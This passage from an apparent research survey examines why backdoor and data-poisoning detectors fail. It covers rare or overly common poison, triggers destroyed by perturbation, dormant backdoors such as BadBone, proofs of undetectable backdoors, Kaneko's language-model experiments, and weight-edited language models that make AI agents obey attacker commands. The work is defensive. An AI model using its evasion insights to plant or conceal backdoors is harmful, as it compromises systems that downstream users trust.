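Activation Clustering, SPECTRE and spectral signatures assume that poisoned and clean examples are separated in the network's activations. In the four dirty-label tests above, Activation Clustering made almost no difference, although Chen and colleagues had reported near-perfect results on this type of attack. At 1.5% poison, the 750 poisoned images would make up about 13% of a single target class, so the group was not unusually small.

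The table doesn't show how many poisoned images each method found. A detector may catch most of them and still leave enough to plant the backdoor again, so the methods may have separated poisoned images from clean ones better than the accuracy figures suggest. Spectral signatures, for instance, removed most of the backdoor's effect in test 3 but hardly any in test 4.

Some attacks deliberately reduce the separation between poisoned and clean samples. SCAn found none of the poisoned images in one such attack, Adaptive-Blend. The assumption that a few neurons carry the backdoor also fails for some attacks.

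### Too few poisoned examples, or too many

Methods that look for a suspicious minority can fail because the poison is too rare, as with 250 documents in a pretraining dataset. In the tests by Abad and colleagues, the poison was probably more often too common to be a minority. They set the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but each class in a dataset with many classes is only a small part of that set, so a low rate can still make up much of the target class. The table shows what 0.5% poison means for a dirty-label attack with one target class.

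| Dataset | Genuine images in the class | Poisoned images | Poisoned share of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 6,000 | 300 | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 250 | 33% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1,300 | about 6,500 | 83% |

On ImageNet-1K, poisoned images would outnumber genuine ones in the target class by five to one even at the lowest rate tested. Spectral signatures would then tend to remove the genuine images, as it did with BadNets on CIFAR-10. This would help to explain why the attack success rate stayed so high after the defence. On CIFAR-100, that rate rose from 41.4% at 0.5% poison to 95.3% at 20%, where the target class would contain 10,000 poisoned images and 500 genuine ones. More poison also makes an attack stronger, so this imbalance is unlikely to be the only cause.

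A defender could catch such an attack by counting labels, since the target class in ImageNet-1K would have 7,800 images while the others have about 1,300. To avoid this, an attacker has to use less poison, and the poisoned images are then a minority of the class again. Benchmarks that apply the same poisoning percentages to every dataset therefore include attacks that are hard for these detectors to catch but easy to notice by other means.

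### When the trigger does not survive the test

Perturbation tests fail when blending or brightening destroys the trigger, and SCALE-UP's results on larger datasets suggest that this may be a practical problem. Its developers measured an average AUROC above 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet, but Abad and colleagues found that attacks on ImageNet-1K still succeeded at least 78.9% of the time in every test with poisoned data. The two studies used different attacks and measures, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the trigger and how much from the default threshold.

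Some backdoors have no added pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies semantic backdoors, in which natural images unrelated to the task lead to the target class. For example, an attacker might train a traffic-sign classifier to label photographs of a certain landmark as "speed limit". Blending or brightening such a photograph damages the landmark as much as the rest of the picture, so there is less reason to expect an unusually stable prediction. Berta and colleagues report that existing detectors do not work well on semantic backdoors. They included SCALE-UP in their comparison.

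Berta and colleagues' own approach is a model-level test for someone who suspects a company that trains models for others. The defender trains fewer than 30 clean and backdoored models on the same task and measures whether the suspect model is closer to the clean ones. With the best settings, the test often separated the two groups completely. It requires the complete clean training set, so it can't help a defender whose data may be poisoned. They also think that an attacker who can only publish poisoned data would find it hard to plant this type of backdoor, because the images are unrelated to the task.

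### Backdoors that are inactive during the test

Model-level detectors, which study a network's behaviour, need a working backdoor to detect. On MNIST, the Narcissus attack succeeded on less than 0.2% of triggered images and the AdvDoor attack on less than 6%, so Abad and colleagues consider it reasonable that these detectors rarely flagged the poisoned networks.

A downloaded model can also change after the test. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports on *BadBone* (2026), an attack that six published defences mostly missed. Its success rate was 0.10% in one test before the user adapted the model and close to 99% in standard tests afterwards. A clean scan therefore applies only to the version scanned, and anyone who adapts a downloaded model should test it again before using it. Searching the adaptation data would not help, because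 the attacker supplied the model and not the data.

### What the proofs cover

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One theorem shows that an attacker can add such a backdoor to a model trained by any procedure. A defender who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and who lacks the attacker's secret key, cannot efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

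Another theorem covers a specific way of training simple networks with one hidden layer. For these networks, no efficient detector, including spectral signatures and SPECTRE, can tell whether the model has a backdoor, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The theorem does not apply to the deep networks in most of the tests above.

Neither theorem directly covers an attacker who controls only the data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a company that trains a model for a client. The company leaves the training data unchanged, but it can choose the random numbers used in training or change the finished model. Someone who uploads altered images to a public dataset can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would be detectable, citing the success of spectral signatures. That is weak support because spectral signatures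 often failed in later tests, so the theorems leave open whether these backdoors are detectable.

One proposed defence is meant to protect a model without detecting the backdoor, by averaging the model's predictions over noisy copies of each input. This works only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a trigger that changes the input more.

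Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker cannot use poisoned labels to plant a trigger rule that is as hard for others to work out as a digital signature is to forge. The network must be able to learn the rule from labelled examples, or the attack fails. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore repeat the training and obtain a network that recognises triggers about equally well.

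In experiments with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, no set-up produced a backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction. The attacker's success and the defender's accuracy rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

Kaneko's proof about reconstructing the trigger rule is of limited help in finding poisoned examples. The defender needs examples already labelled as triggered or not triggered, which is the information the search is supposed to provide. The proof does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves instead of passing the rule to the model only through labels.

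### Backdoors without poisoned data

A backdoor made by editing a model's weights leaves no poisoned examples to find. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack that edits a released language model in this way so that an AI agent built on it carries out the attacker's commands.

Microsoft researchers developed a backdoor technique that makes large changes to a model's weights in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. They found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual changes when asked to inspect the weights, but that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original model. Microsoft recommends comparing every saved version with the model it supposedly came from, both before deployment and after each update. The company has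 not seen attackers use the technique.

Comparing a model with the originally released version reveals only what changed after that release. If the developer trained the original on poisoned data, both copies contain the same backdoor and the comparison shows no difference.
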